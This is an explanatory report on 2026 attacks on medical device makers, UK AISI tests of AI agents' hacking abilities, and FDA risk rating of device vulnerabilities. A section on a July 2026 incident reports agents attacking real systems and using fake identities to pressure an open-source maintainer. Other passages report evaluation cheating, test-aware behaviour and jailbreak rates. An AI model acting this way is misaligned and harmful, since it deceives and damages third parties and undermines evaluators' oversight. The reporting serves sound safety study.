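DHI's *Medtech breaches keep hitting corporate IT, not devices* (2026) reports that ShinyHunters was also among the groups that claimed an attack on Abbott. Much less is public about the attacks on Abbott, iRhythm (which makes wearable heart monitors), AdaptHealth (which supplies home medical equipment) and Cook Medical (which makes catheters and stents). DHI lists the targets across the industry as internal applications, billing systems, customer portals and one outside company's platform.

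### Boston Scientific from 25 August to 8 September

Boston Scientific makes pacemakers, defibrillators, loop recorders and nerve stimulators. It posted updates throughout its August outage, so the effects on clinics are easier to follow than in the other cases.

The company detected the attack on 25 August, and its network went down. *When a device maker goes dark* (Shryock, 2026) reported that the company's plant in Cork, Ireland, sent staff home the same day. On 26 August the company said that it could not process or ship customers' orders and had no date for a full recovery.

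Late on 27 August, Boston Scientific's *Update on recent cybersecurity incident* (2026) gave the first account of the medical effects. Implanted heart devices were working normally, and clinics could still read data sent by patients already enrolled in remote monitoring. But clinics could not activate home transmitters for patients with new pacemakers and defibrillators, so staff could only read those devices' recordings in person, with a programmer. The incident had also disrupted manufacturing.

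New loop recorders could not connect to patients' phones. Clinic staff had to activate each recorder with a separate clinic app so that it would record heart rhythms properly. Staff could then collect the recordings only when the patient came in.

On 28 August the company added that it had no evidence of a greater risk to the networks of hospitals that used its devices. A day later it said that the intruder had reached only certain "on-premise" systems, meaning computers at its own sites, and that the company's cloud systems were unaffected. On 30 August it reported no sign of unauthorised activity since the 25th.

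The outage therefore lasted much longer than any intruder activity the company could see after detection. A company that finds an intruder has to isolate its systems, investigate them and check each one before switching it back on, so a very brief attack can cause weeks of disruption.

The major distribution centres had resumed shipping most products by 3 September, though a backlog remained. By 5 September those centres were working at or above their usual level, all the sterilisation plants were running and most factories were operating again, according to MedTech Dive. The last of the known effects on heart patients ended on 8 September, when Boston Scientific's *Cardiac Device Remote Monitoring Activation Capability Restored* (2026) told clinics they could enrol new patients again. The company still had no date for a complete recovery.

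Enrolment resumed five days after the company reported that it was shipping again. Restoring shipping first is defensible, because a hospital may have to cancel an operation if a device is missing, while a clinic can check a new implant in person. But it left patients who had just received an implant waiting the longest.

### Later findings on cause and data loss

Boston Scientific has not publicly explained how the August attacker got in. According to Insurance Journal's *Boston Scientific Says Unlikely to Meet 2026 Forecast After Cyberattack Disruption* (2026), the company's regulatory filing gave the cause as "unauthorized activity", a broad term. A spokesperson declined to tell The Record, a cybersecurity news site, whether ransomware was involved, and no group had claimed the attack by late August. The investigation was still open on 8 September.

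In its 3 September update, the company could not yet tell whether the attacker had taken personal data. In November, it said the August attack had not affected customer or patient data, according to *Boston Scientific hit by vishing attack impacting 177,789 people* (Markovic, 2026). The 177,789 people had their data stolen in an unrelated attack in May, when someone used phone calls to trick their way into the company's cloud business applications. Between 7 and 12 May, the attacker took names, Social Security numbers, and medical and insurance information.

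*Boston Scientific Data Breach Exposes 177,000 People* (Arghire, 2026) gives a matching total. ThreatRoundup's *One Phone Call, 117,789 Records* (2026) gives a figure exactly 60,000 lower, which looks like a mistyped digit. It also reports that the theft did not involve data from remote monitoring or connected devices, and that the company's review confirmed the loss of personal data only on 5 November. Boston Scientific had noticed the intrusion almost six months earlier, on 12 May. After a new attack, an early statement that the company knows of no data loss is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

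### Why the implants kept working

Everything a pacemaker needs to pace the heart is inside the body, so it would have kept treating the patient even if the monitoring service had gone down too. The clinic's programmer communicates with the implant directly, and a clinician at the bedside could take over if an outage interrupted a remote programming session. A future implant that relied on a server for treatment decisions would lose this protection unless it could fall back on its own settings.

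Remote monitoring needs servers, yet it kept running for enrolled patients. The monitoring service probably ran separately from the systems that failed, perhaps among the cloud systems that Boston Scientific reported as unaffected. This is inferred from which services stopped, because the company has not published the layout of its networks.

The separation was also incomplete. Clinics could not activate new transmitters or pair new loop recorders, so at least one step in enrolment must have relied on something the outage disabled. Boston Scientific did not say what that was. Such dependencies are easy to overlook because they cause no trouble until the corporate network fails. Engineers at other manufacturers could look for them by listing everything a clinic does with a device in its first week and checking which corporate systems each step uses.

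An outage shows whether the medical service keeps running when the corporate network stops, but not whether an intruder could cross from the corporate network into the medical service. Nothing public suggests that the August attacker tried to. An attacker who wants a ransom, or wants to halt a company's business, does not need to reach the implants once orders and shipping have stopped.

The May theft is a reason for caution. Intruders reached the company's cloud applications in that attack and computers on its own sites in August. By the company's account, neither attack touched monitoring data, which is mildly encouraging. The systems on which engineers build and approve software for implants and programmers need the strongest separation, and the company did not discuss them in its August and September updates.

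Boston Scientific's early assurances were also limited. Its detailed statement on 27 August covered heart devices. For other products, such as nerve stimulators, the company said only that it knew of no effect on devices "not connected to a Boston Scientific network". By 8 September it was reporting no evidence that the incident had impaired its products' function, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Boston Scientific Restores Operations After Cybersecurity Incident*.

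### How patients could still come to harm

A patient waiting for an implant depends on the manufacturer's ordinary business systems. Jacob Krell, a security specialist whom Shryock quotes, pointed out that a late shipment of a heart device can mean a cancelled operation. Hospitals cannot always substitute another company's product at the last minute, since doctors choose particular devices and plan procedures around them. A week's delay may make little difference to a routine replacement but could be dangerous for someone whose heart is pausing.

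Boston Scientific does not say in its updates how many operations were postponed, and its sales are a poor way to estimate the number. Boston Scientific (2026) reported third-quarter sales of $5.138 billion, up 1.5%. In July it had forecast growth of 3% to 5%, according to The Stack, a technology news site. Sales therefore fell roughly $75 million to $180 million short of the forecast. Some of the shortfall probably reflects operations that hospitals postponed or carried out with a competitor's product. J.P. Morgan analysts argued that a missed procedure means a missed sale for Boston Scientific, which sells more single-use products than Stryker does.

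But the company had already cut its forecasts twice that year because important parts of its business were struggling, so the attack may explain only part of the gap. A lost sale also did not affect a patient who received a competitor's device on the planned day.

A survey of hospitals would be far more informative. In 2024, an attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical bills in the United States, interrupted payments to doctors. Within weeks, the American Medical Association surveyed practices and found that more than a third had their claim payments suspended. A similar survey about delayed implants could quantify the harm from an attack on a device maker.

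The gap in monitoring affected fewer patients. Estimates of 1.25 to 1.7 million heart devices implanted worldwide each year imply about 48,000 to 65,000 every two weeks. If Boston Scientific made a tenth of them, which is only a guess, 5,000 to 6,500 patients could have received one of its devices during the outage. Fewer would have missed out on monitoring, since some patients would not have been enrolled anyway and some devices never shipped.

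The risk was modest for most of these patients, because their pacemakers and defibrillators were treating them and kept recordings to send once monitoring started. But without remote monitoring, doctors may not learn of a rhythm problem until weeks later, and a lead is most likely to shift out of place in the first weeks after surgery. People with new loop recorders lost more of the benefit of their device, because a loop recorder is useful only when someone sees the recording. A clinic that knew about the outage could call these patients in if it had the staff.

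Checking manufacturing records can delay recovery even after the computers are running again. The software used to make and track implants is part of a validated quality system, so the manufacturer must be able to show that the software works as intended. Krell argued that if an attack had affected production or quality data, Boston Scientific might have to prove that those records were intact before returning to normal. Restoring a server does not prove that a batch was sterilised or that a component passed its test. Boston Scientific has not reported any damage to such records.

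An attacker who quietly changed quality records could do more harm than one who locked them. Locked records stop production, which everybody notices, but a false record might let a faulty device through. There is no evidence that this happened in any of the 2026 attacks.

### How much the count of attacks proves

Seven medical technology companies disclosed cyberattacks in the first half of 2026, and none of the attacks compromised a device, according to DHI. DHI names six: Stryker, Abbott, Intuitive, Medtronic, iRhythm and UFP Technologies, which makes components for medical products. The August attack on Boston Scientific fits the same pattern. Daniel Bardenstein, who runs the security company Manifest Cyber, told DHI that the everyday reality is "hacking the company that makes the pacemaker" and not the pacemaker itself.

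This is good evidence about where attackers go first, and it should affect how hospitals vet their suppliers. FDA's requirements before sale and most hospital assessments focus on the device. A hospital that asked only about a pacemaker's encryption would have learned nothing about its own exposure to the August outage.

The count is much weaker evidence that devices are hard to reach, because it covers only seven cases and six months. If one in ten attacks on device makers led to a compromised device, there would still be a nearly 50% chance that none of the seven did. If one in three did, the chance would be about 6%. The attackers whose motives are known or suspected also mostly wanted money or disruption. DHI quotes Jamie Singer of FTI Consulting, who says most of the attacks she has seen on these companies involved data theft and extortion.

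The count also leaves out attacks that companies had not yet disclosed. Boston Scientific discovered its May theft in the first half of the year but notified state regulators in November, so an article published in August could not include it. Other companies may have similar cases that they are still investigating or have not discovered.

Nearly all the information about devices comes from the companies that were attacked, which have an interest in reassuring customers. Some of their claims are easier to check than others. Boston Scientific's statement that programmers kept working and monitoring data kept arriving is credible, because thousands of clinics would have noticed a failure. The company also volunteered bad news, disclosing the enrolment failure two days after the attack. Clinics cannot check whether an intruder looked at device software or design files, because only the company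 and its investigators can see that evidence.

Outsiders are also learning less about how attacks happen. Shryock cites a report by the Identity Theft Resource Center, an American non-profit, which found that nearly every organisation breached in 2020 disclosed how the attack took place, but only about 30% did by the end of 2025. Other manufacturers need that information to tell whether they have the same weakness.

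### Whether AI played a part

No public evidence shows that an AI agent took part in any of these attacks. The attack on Intuitive began with phishing messages, and the May attack on Boston Scientific began with deceptive phone calls. Criminals used both methods long before AI agents existed. AI can now write convincing messages and imitate voices, so it could have helped, but the companies have not reported that it did.

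This lack of evidence supports only a weak conclusion, because companies rarely publish enough about an intrusion for outsiders to judge. Boston Scientific, for example, has not disclosed how the August attacker got in. An intruder who used an AI agent to find a way in might also leave much the same traces as one who used ordinary tools, so investigators might need the agent's own records to tell the difference.

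Criminals are already using such agents elsewhere. The American Hospital Association (AHA) alerted its members to an FBI report of 13 November on attackers using ARTEX, an open-source AI agent tool. The AHA's notice does not link the tool to any attack on a device maker.

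## Finding out what AI agents can do in security tests

The 2026 attacks on device makers reveal little about AI agents, because the companies published little about how the intruders worked. In a test, researchers can watch an agent from start to finish and count how often it succeeds. Many of the most detailed published tests come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that has measured the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. In April 2026, AISI reported that a model had for the first time completed its simulated attack on a weakly defended company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In November, a newer model broke into a much better protected network in all twelve attempts.

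### How a cyber range works

A cyber range is a simulated computer network for testing attack and defence. Testers set up the machines, connect an AI agent to them and give it a goal, such as taking over the whole network. Without their help, the agent then has to plan the attack, notice when something fails and try something else. A run ends when the agent reaches the goal or uses up its budget, which testers usually set in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model reads and writes.

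An agent solves a range if it completes the entire attack without human help. Testers also count the steps it completes, because an agent that stalls two-thirds of the way through has still broken into the network. The same model can succeed in one run and fail in the next, so testers repeat each test, though often only about ten times because the runs are long.

Testers use cyber ranges because simpler tests leave out the hardest part of an attack. In a capture-the-flag task, the agent must break into one system and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI uses 95 such tasks at four levels of difficulty. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that a year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview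 succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks.

These scores are less exact than they look. Digital Watch gives Mythos Preview 68.6% on the expert tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 71.4%, but that 2.8-point gap is smaller than the difference between the two reports' scores for Mythos Preview. More importantly, a real intrusion involves dozens of steps across several machines and can take human experts days or weeks, so an agent that is good at every step could still lose track partway through.

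### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, from the first look around to full control. AISI estimates that it would take a human about 20 hours. Cooling Tower has only seven steps, but they end in an industrial control system, a computer system that runs machinery. Of AISI's ranges, it comes closest to equipment with physical effects.

| Range | Model | Runs solved | Reported in 2026 |
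|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None (16 steps on average) | April |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 (22 steps on average) | April |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, then 3 of 10 in later tests | Spring |
| The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | May |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | None | April |
| Cooling Tower | GPT-5.5 | None | Spring |
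| Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | May |

The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones may be partly luck. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable, a gap at least that large would still appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. The Cooling Tower result is firmer in one respect, because a single success shows that a model can complete the attack.

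Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower in April after getting stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the range. AISI warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. A month later, the newer version got through both the office and industrial parts.

In both ranges, the testers give the agent access to the network at the start. AISI describes the networks as small and undefended. No security staff respond to the attack, the usual defensive software is missing, and the agent faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, vulnerable company networks once someone had given it access to them.

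However, the success rates probably understate what the same model could do on the same network, because the testers limited how many tokens it could use. In April each run could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit. AISI expected it to do better with more tokens, and a criminal group or a government with enough money could exceed the limit.

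AISI's descriptions of its ranges mention no medical devices or radio links. Cooling Tower comes closest, but an agent can reach an industrial controller over a network, while exploiting many of the published implant flaws requires someone with radio equipment near the patient. The ranges resemble a device maker's office network or a hospital network much more than a pacemaker.

### Zero Energy

AISI built its next range, Zero Energy, to last. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and it took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The designers listed likely lines of attack and tried to close them. They had deliberately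 left a weak route for the agent to find in the earlier ranges, but not in this one, so nobody knew in advance whether a way in existed.

Three OpenAI models attempted it, with the results that AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December. Constantin gives the times and costs:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
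| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated fault in the testing equipment cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The medians are a better guide to what an attacker could expect than GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes, cost about $50 and led press reports. Even the median cost is less than most security consultants charge for a day. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, so at the 95% confidence level its true success rate on this network is at least 78%.

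Some coverage compared the model's five hours with the five months that people spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares the time needed to pass a test with the time needed to build it. The comparison does not show how long a skilled human team would take to break into Zero Energy.

AISI seems to have been most struck by how the Astra models got in. They treated the network as an open research problem, formed and tested hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its ranges before. A defender can prepare for known techniques by looking for the weaknesses they exploit, but that helps less against an attacker who looks for new weaknesses.

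The test had several limits, which do not all point the same way:

- The testers had switched off the safeguards that make the models refuse to help with hacking. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's technical report, says the results therefore do not reflect the models in public use.
- Automated security controls were running, but no security team was watching or responding.
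- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details.
- The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users. An attacker had fewer ways in but also less to search.
- The models had no internet access, which denied them outside tools and information.

The results are still relevant to device makers despite the setup error, which put the models roughly where an intruder would be after getting into one part of a company's network. The attacks of 2026 on Stryker, Medtronic and others suggest that intruders get that far quite often. Zero Energy had no real users, so the models could not use the sort of deception that human attackers favour and that was used against Intuitive and Boston Scientific. AISI plans to start tests of the next version from both outside and inside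 the network, to separate breaking in from moving around afterwards.

The lack of defenders is a much bigger gap. If a company has a security team on duty, the team has plenty of time to notice an attack that lasts 15 hours. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compared GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's average success rate at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities was 100%, up from Sol's 85%, but at avoiding detection Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports no successful attacks against fully hardened targets.

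That last result seems to conflict with the result on Zero Energy, which AISI also calls a secure network. But "hardened" has no agreed definition, and the two organisations used different targets and probably different time limits. Most likely, the Astra models can defeat good standard protection when nobody is monitoring the network, while targets with stronger protection still withstood attack in Irregular's tests. Irregular nonetheless concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems if someone used it for attacks.

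OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its own risk policy. Under that policy, a model qualifies if it can produce working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. AISI says the Zero Energy results support the rating. They fit the second condition well but are less relevant to the first, because Zero Energy was one simulated company.

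### How quickly the results have changed

GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra then solved it in every run that finished. AISI cautions that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, so the true improvement may be smaller than it appears. Even so, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

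AISI also tracks progress by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a set rate of reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate for 80% reliability was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the first rate, tasks become about three times as long in a year, and at the second, almost six times. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

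Software tasks show similar growth. METR, a research non-profit, had estimated a doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024. In November 2026, its *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* put the figure at about 3.6 months. The agreement is some evidence that AISI's results aren't specific to its own tests, although cybersecurity and software engineering require many of the same skills and a few models drive both trends.

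The measure has started to fail because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's set. They did so even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, a small fraction of what the ranges allow. Once a model passes the hardest task available, testers know its limit is higher but not how much higher. AISI said in May that it could not tell whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. The Astra results favour the faster trend, but they come from a different kind of test, so nobody can plot them on the same curve.

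Manufacturers should be wary of extending these curves over the ten years that a heart implant stays in the body, because growth at this rate cannot continue forever on a fixed set of tasks, and the tests measure networks and software rather than implants. The short-term change is more useful for planning. In about seven months, the strongest publicly tested models went from sometimes defeating an unprotected network to always defeating a well-protected but unmonitored one, so a security assessment that assumed the abilities of early 2026 was out of date before the end of the year.

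### Flaws that nobody knew about

Ranges test whether AI can carry out a whole attack. Researchers have separately tested whether it can find zero-days, which are vulnerabilities unknown to a product's makers. In AISI's April evaluation, Mythos Preview could find and exploit vulnerabilities by itself when testers told it to and gave it network access. According to the research group Epoch AI, Anthropic thought this ability dangerous enough to start an initiative worth more than $100 million to help secure critical software.

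Epoch AI sets out the case of sceptics who think Anthropic exaggerated. They point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and was released without causing a catastrophe. This is a fair objection to predictions of immediate disaster, but a weaker argument about the ability itself, because OpenAI had put strict safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.5. Attackers also need time to turn a new tool into a working operation, and a victim may not know for months what happened.

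In November, the security firm Forescout ran the test most relevant to medical devices. Its researchers used a set of AI tools to examine ten popular versions of the software that lets small devices communicate over a network. *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026) reports that the researchers found 99 vulnerabilities in 90 hours, work they estimated would otherwise have taken nine months. The URGENT/11 flaws, found in many medical devices, were in this kind of software.

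If Forescout's own estimate of nine months means about 1,440 working hours, the AI tools were around 16 times faster. Seven of the ten programs came from the company's earlier work on such vulnerabilities, so its researchers were already familiar with the material. People also ran the tools and checked the results, so the study measured a human team using AI, not an agent working alone. A flaw in networking software does not by itself give an attacker control of a device, because that depends on how the manufacturer used the software and what other protections surround it.

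Software makers are already affected. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in early November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

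More patches help implants less than they help laptops that update automatically, for the same reasons that slowed the SweynTooth repairs. Attackers can also learn from each published patch that a flaw existed, and AI makes it quicker to look for products that still have it.

### The July 2026 incident

AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times using several models, with internet access on and safeguards off. In ten of those runs, in July 2026, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

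In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. To get the code approved, the agent created fake online identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer spotted the malicious code and rejected it. AISI reported no harm from any of the attempts.

The behaviour occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, which is high for something nobody had asked for. It was not confined to a single company's model, but calculating a rate for each model would require knowing how many of the runs each one had.

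*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published on 23 October, describes how AISI replayed the scenario to find out why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not reduce the rate of attacks. Yet when researchers asked it separately about the same conduct, it often answered that the attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. This makes the improvement hard to interpret, since a model that behaves better because it suspects a test might not behave better outside one.

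Anthropic, in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Other developers have the problem too. On 28 September AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind, on software that other people depend on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. According to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests over the summer. In most cases they got in by simple means, such as reusing exposed login details.

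Some of this may come from how the agents pursue a goal. On 21 July, AISI also reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber ability. A model that looks for any route to a high score may take one its testers did not intend, and a route through a stranger's software can look much like a route through the simulation. An AI agent can therefore cause harm even when no person wants it to. Cheating can also make a model seem better at the intended task than it is. On 1 October, AISI described the security changes it had made to its tests and the work that remained. When it tested Zero Energy in November, it kept internet access off throughout.

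### What stands between these abilities and the public

Members of the public cannot use GPT-6.2 Astra as AISI did. OpenAI trains its models to refuse disallowed requests for help with hacking, monitors how people use them, and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around such refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

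The share of these requests that got through therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. This is only a rough guide to how much depends on the monitoring, because real attempts are not independent and repeated ones might get an account closed. In February 2026, AISI also reported an automated technique that produces jailbreaks able to defeat the best-defended systems. But a long intrusion needs many harmful requests, so a safeguard that misses one may still catch the next.

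Companies also restrict who can use the most capable versions of their models. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that in May, Anthropic was giving Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations and OpenAI was reserving its less restricted models for security specialists it had vetted. OpenAI has kept a similar scheme for GPT-6.2, with monitoring still in place, according to Thesis9.

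Restricting a model's release delays wider access to its abilities, but competitors can shorten that delay by releasing similar models. Anthropic had estimated that another company would take six to 18 months to release a model with abilities like those of Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 nearly matched it within about a month.

Open-weight models are harder to control. Their developers publish the files that make up the model, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. The developer can't monitor how that copy is used or cut off access to it. Users can also retrain it to weaken its refusals. AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, that gap was six to ten months. In a joint test, AISI and its American counterpart found that another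 open-weight model, Kimi K3, also trailed the leading closed models from the United States.

AISI was testing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If the gap between closed and open-weight models stays the same, an open-weight model with similar abilities could appear in the first half of 2027, and no provider could restore its safeguards once someone removed them. However, the gap is an average over many tasks, and open-weight models may take longer to match the ability to carry out long attacks on well-protected networks. A hospital or device maker that relies on providers' safeguards for part of its protection should expect them to limit access to a given level of ability for months rather than years.

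Attackers are already using AI, without waiting for the best models. On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency attributed the lower cost of these attacks to freely available hacking tools combined with cheap open models, or with access to commercial models through illegal resellers. Of these tools, Artex, the one in the FBI report that the American Hospital Association passed to its members, was attracting the most attention. It was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

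The NCSC's account differs sharply from the Zero Energy test. The attackers' agents worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run, but they gave the attackers no ability that a typical attacker would have lacked, and none of the weaknesses they exploited was new. An agent can now take minutes to find a forgotten password or unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years. This is the more immediate problem for most organisations, because a device maker or hospital with such a weakness can now be a target even if it isn't important enough to attract a patient human attacker.

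Ordinary defences are also still valuable. The NCSC said that standard good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, and that current tools are noisy enough for defenders to detect easily, although future ones may not be. A week later, in response to Zero Energy, the NCSC told all organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of AI models had changed their risk. The two messages are compatible, because most attackers in late 2026 were still using AI to find weaknesses that had been left unfixed, while the strongest models, with their safeguards off, could already find a way through a network whose builders had tried to remove every weakness.

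## Rating the risk to patients when the attacker may be an AI agent

Security tests of AI agents measure what an attacker could do to a computer network, but whoever is responsible for an implant has to decide how likely a particular weakness is to injure a patient, and whether that risk is acceptable. FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) sets out a method for this. The guidance predates AI agents but is still current. FDA updated its guidance on new devices in early 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) describes the update as a supplement to the 2016 document. The method can be used for attacks by AI agents, provided that assessors recheck why they rated a weakness as hard to exploit.

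### Exploitability and severity of harm

The manufacturer estimates two things for each vulnerability: its exploitability, and how badly a patient could be hurt if someone did exploit it. FDA suggests five levels of severity, taken from an international standard on risk management for medical devices:

| Level | Harm to the patient |
|---|---|
| Negligible | Inconvenience or temporary discomfort |
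| Minor | Temporary injury that needs no professional treatment |
| Serious | Injury that needs professional treatment |
| Critical | Permanent impairment or life-threatening injury |
| Catastrophic | Death |

The same kind of weakness can pose different levels of risk to patients in different products. FDA contrasts a thermometer that gives a wrong reading with an insulin pump that gives a wrong dose.

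The manufacturer then combines the two estimates to decide whether the risk is controlled (low enough to accept) or uncontrolled. It counts only the risk that remains after existing protections. These include "compensating controls", safeguards that users add outside the device. For example, a hospital might disconnect a device from its network if the device works safely without one.

FDA illustrates the decision with a grid but leaves each manufacturer to define its own process. A company might draw its grid like this:

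| Exploitability | Negligible | Minor | Serious | Critical | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Controlled | Unclear | Uncontrolled | Uncontrolled | Uncontrolled |
| Medium | Controlled | Controlled | Unclear | Uncontrolled | Uncontrolled |
| Low | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled | Unclear | Unclear |

FDA accepts that some cases will be unclear but still wants a yes-or-no decision on whether the risk in each is controlled. A manufacturer can usually address a controlled risk with a routine update that it need not report as a correction. An uncontrolled risk calls for a repair as quickly as possible, with deadlines that depend on the circumstances.

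In one of FDA's examples of controlled risk, malicious software gets onto a blood gas analyser but does not change the data or affect how the device works. In another, a badly configured database lets an outsider read patients' records but not edit them. FDA does not count a loss of privacy as patient harm in this method, so the thefts of personal data from Medtronic and Boston Scientific in 2026, which privacy law covers, would not appear on the grid.

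### Why past attacks are a poor guide to future ones

Engineers can estimate the risk of ordinary faults from how often those faults have happened before. Abbott estimated from earlier updates that 0.003% of pacemakers would stop working during the 2017 update. This forecast was reasonable because the next few hundred thousand pacemakers would respond to an update much like the last few hundred thousand.

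The same reasoning works badly for deliberate attacks. Suppose nobody attacks any of 465,000 pacemakers in a year. If attacks were independent, happened at a steady rate and were always discovered, a statistician could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about one per 155,000 patients a year. But attackers choose their targets and learn from each other, so one person who publishes a working method can expose every device of that type on the same day. The rate can also change when an attack becomes cheaper, even if the device stays the same.

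Counts of known vulnerabilities are no better as a substitute, because they depend on how much people report. FDA's *MDDT Summary of Evidence and Basis of Qualification*, a review of a scoring tool, reports that US government advisories disclosed about one medical-device vulnerability a month before the 2016 guidance and more than four a month afterwards.

FDA acknowledges that the probability of an attack is often very difficult to estimate. In such cases, conventional practice for medical devices is to use a reasonable worst-case estimate or set the probability to one, and FDA accepts both. However, if the probability is always one, the rating depends only on severity, and every flaw that could kill a patient is treated as an emergency, even one that an attacker could exploit only in a laboratory. FDA therefore suggests that manufacturers use a vulnerability scoring system instead.

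### Adapting severity scores to medical devices

FDA's example is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), whose designers had office computers in mind. FDA contracted MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, to write a supplement for medical devices. The supplement, *Rubric for Applying CVSS to Medical Devices* (Coley and Chase, 2019), leads the scorer through questions about each part of the score. It has separate questions about personal data, diagnosis and treatment, and flags any answer that could affect patient safety. If the scorer does not know an answer, the scorer must assume the worst case.

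Scoring a flaw accurately can require knowing how the device was built. If a pacemaker's home monitor can only read the implant's data, a flaw in the monitor affects the monitor alone. But a manufacturer might have saved money by reusing software from the clinic's programmer, leaving the monitor with functions that could change the implant's settings. The same flaw would then affect the implant too, and the score would rise. A scorer who had read only the monitor's manual would miss this. Coley and Chase therefore recommend scoring in a group that includes engineers and people who understand the effects on patients.

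Scores need this help because scorers often disagree. FDA reports that two US government bodies scored the same medical-device vulnerabilities and matched on every part of the score for only about 37% of them. They agreed least about the consequences of an attack, the part that matters most to patients.

MITRE tried the rubric with four manufacturers. When teams rescored six known vulnerabilities, three kept the same severity band, two dropped and one rose from 5.3 to 8.0. In the last case, the manufacturer had originally considered only the effects the outside researcher described. Separate teams within a company also agreed on the band for all three vulnerabilities they both scored. These results are encouraging, but the trial was very small and the participants themselves judged whether the new scores were more accurate. FDA called the data "thin" but approved the rubric for assessing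 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in devices already on sale.

In the rubric, Coley and Chase tell scorers to ignore how hard it would be to discover a flaw or work out how to exploit it, and to assume that the attacker already has full knowledge of the product and any software that automates the attack. Scarce expertise has therefore never lowered a base score, so AI agents give no reason to raise one. Version 3 of the scoring system has an optional adjustment for whether working attack software exists, but it can reduce a score by no more than 9%.

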